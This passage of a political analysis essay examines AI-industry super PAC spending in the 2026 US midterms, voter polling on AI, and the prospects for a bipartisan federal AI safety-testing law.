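The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First (not Politico's pollster of the same name), wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Both favor some rules, such as protections for children online, and they differ most over state laws.

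Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, so both were spending to gain allies in whichever party won. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by June on dozens of races from Texas to Montana. The network also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, where the two sides were fighting over state AI rules.

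A large part of the total went into the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

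In Republican primaries, the industry tended to leave AI out of its campaign messages. American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". American Mission presumably expected a message about rivalry with China to work better than one about AI.

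Both networks then pulled back. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) predicted that the biggest spending would come in the autumn. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. In October even OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

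### Did AI move votes in November?

Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. This is the best evidence that AI changed how people voted, because they were voting on the data centers themselves rather than on a candidate with many other positions. It also fits Annenberg's finding that opposition to nearby data centers rose quickly in both parties. But campaigners usually put such measures on the ballot where many people already oppose a project, so the same vote elsewhere might have been closer. People can also reject a data center because of their electricity bills, without considering extinction risk.

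The evidence from candidates is much weaker. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) concludes that anger over data centers helped Democrats win key races. Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue. Both can be right, since an issue can matter in a few places without dominating the campaign.

The South Carolina Senate race is the usual example. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham, the most they spent on any competitive general election race. Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But Democrats also won Senate races that year in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where they hadn't won one in decades, so Graham might have lost even if AI had not been an issue.

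Stan cites a Fortune tally that supports the same point more broadly. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by Public First, which wanted more regulation. If voters had been punishing candidates allied with the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The tally shows no sign of that, though there were too few such races to rule it out. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

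The most quoted figures on tech money are even weaker evidence about AI, because most of the money came from crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, including $64 million spent in a failed attempt to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown out of an Ohio Senate seat.

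White's second article also shows how a super PAC's advertised success rate can mislead. Fairshake, the main crypto group, claimed a rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Any group can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, and Leading the Future's safe seats will raise its rate in the same way.

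In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as a top issue. If AI moved those voters from an even split to 60–40 in favor of the more cautious candidate, the margin among them would shift by 20 points and the overall margin by 1.2 points. An effect of roughly that size would decide only the very closest races. Detecting it would require comparing similar districts where candidates did and did not campaign on AI, because a list of winners and losers would not be enough.

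### Which party voters trust with AI

Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 20 percent thought Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent chose Democrats. Another 33 percent said neither party was good on it, and 24 percent saw little difference, according to The Washington Times (2026).

In April, a Fox News poll found 51 percent for Democrats and 46 percent for Republicans. The two polls look very different because almost everyone in the Fox News one picked a party. The Democrats' 5-point lead has a margin of error of about 6 points. Independents chose Democrats by 54 to 46, and 13 percent of Republicans also chose Democrats.

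The last column of the table includes only people who chose a party, which removes most of the difference in format. All figures are percentages.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or little difference | Democrats' share of those choosing a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19 | 20 | 57 | 49 |
| Fox News, April | 51 | 46 | – | 53 |
| AP-NORC, September | 23 | 21 | 39 | 52 |
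| ABC News, October | 26 | 19 | 49 | 58 |

Only the ABC News poll shows a lead clearly larger than chance would produce, and by then Republicans were doing badly on nearly every issue. Many voters who picked a party in the Fox News poll would probably have answered "neither" in the NBC poll. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in 2026, which is fairly good news for a coalition, because a party that voters trust more on an issue has a reason to keep the other party out of it.

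### The case for a common minimum

People who believe in a coalition argue that lawmakers need only find one rule they can each defend to their own voters, even if they disagree about why AI is dangerous or how far to go. Safety testing before release is the obvious candidate, since equal shares of Republicans and Democrats support it. Republicans can present it as national security and Democrats as consumer protection. Lawmakers who want a pause can accept testing as a first step, while those who fear a pause can accept it as a way to avoid one.

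Another question in Politico's September poll supports this view. Respondents imagined that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-two percent said they would stop and hope that other labs did the same, while 38 percent would continue. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, reports that 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans would stop, though the poll's other published figures group respondents by 2024 vote rather than party.

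Majorities on both sides support the halt, and the gap between them is 11 points, about the same as on the risk itself. Support among Trump voters is higher than the 44 percent who chose a pause, even though the question offered no guarantee that competitors would stop. The difference is that this halt depends on evidence of danger, which a developer would get from tests. I would not read much more into the result, because people risk nothing by taking a bold position on a hypothetical. Wilkins goes too far in concluding that most people would end the whole AI buildout or that a candidate opposed to AI would easily defeat one who favored it.

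Solender also argues that Congress still works across party lines after a crisis. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, it passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. The first two are poor models for AI legislation because they gave money to nearly every state. The gun law is a closer model because it imposed restrictions, but it passed within weeks of mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. The AI incidents of summer 2026 killed nobody, so if the comparison holds, a testing law may have to wait for an incident with victims.

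Congress has never properly tested support for the common minimum. Republicans and Democrats wrote testing bills together, which they would not have done if the idea were hopeless, but Congress recessed for the election without voting on them. The bills may have lacked the votes, or leaders who opposed them may have kept them off the floor. Which explanation is right should become clear after January, when leaders who say they want AI legislation will control the floor in both chambers.

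### What could break a coalition

Politicians can ignore public worry about AI if people vote on prices and health care. Johnson sent the House home in September at the height of the alarm, and although his party lost its majority, there is little reason to think that AI was the cause. Voters' priorities therefore explain why nothing happened, but they are a less convincing reason to expect an alliance to break, because voters who won't punish a Republican for ignoring AI are also unlikely to punish one for supporting a testing bill.

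Industry money is a weaker objection than it was a year ago. Leading the Future could not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation, lost the November contest it spent the most on, and put most of its general election money into races where it could not change the result. It also faces a rival network with money from the same industry. Still, a super PAC can work by frightening people it never targets, as White says of crypto, and Wilkins argues that politicians in both parties fear the AI industry's money. Election results can't show how many lawmakers kept quiet to avoid Bores's fate. But the industry's spending now has a poor record, and politicians won't keep fearing it unless it succeeds.

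Rivalry with China divides people over a pause much more than over testing. In the April Fox News poll, competition with other countries was the only one of six areas in which more voters thought AI helped than hurt, by 38 to 32 percent. Supporters of limits have to take that view into account, and several politicians now do so by pairing limits at home with toughness toward China. Hickenlooper wants to win the race and regulate the most advanced models. Slotkin combined her pause with an end to chip sales, so that China would find it harder to catch up while American companies waited. Trump's condition in November was that guardrails should not leave the country far behind. A few weeks of testing before each release would probably meet that condition, but an open-ended pause would not.

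A stronger objection is that people distrust the AI companies for different reasons, and not all of them believe in extinction risk. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are burning through so much money, and ask why the government can't simply use existing laws. Trump also suspected the executives' motives, but saw a conspiracy that pleased only China. People with such different suspicions can vote together against a favor to the industry, as senators did in 2025, but they have more trouble writing a law because each group wants to fix a different problem. For example, a federal testing program looks like a safeguard to people who fear losing control of AI, but people who think the companies are exaggerating can see it as the government endorsing the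 companies' sales pitch.

Preemption makes this worse because a testing law is unlikely to pass alone. Republicans who dislike state AI laws will ask for a federal override of them in exchange, and lawmakers who fear extinction could still disagree about whether to accept. Giving up state laws for three years might well be worth it if the federal tests are good, but if they are weak, the trade removes the only binding rules there are. The House draft ran into trouble over this within a week in June, and a bigger Democratic majority gives the party's left less reason to compromise.

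I think the greater danger is that the midterms gave Democrats an incentive to make AI safety their own issue. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that a select committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", and Slotkin attacked Republicans when she announced her pause. That may be good politics before a presidential election, but if party-cue theory is right, it would also teach Republican voters that worrying about AI is something Democrats do. That matters because a testing bill needs at least four Republican senators. Van Hollen's plan carries less of this risk because it begins with bills that Republicans have already helped write.
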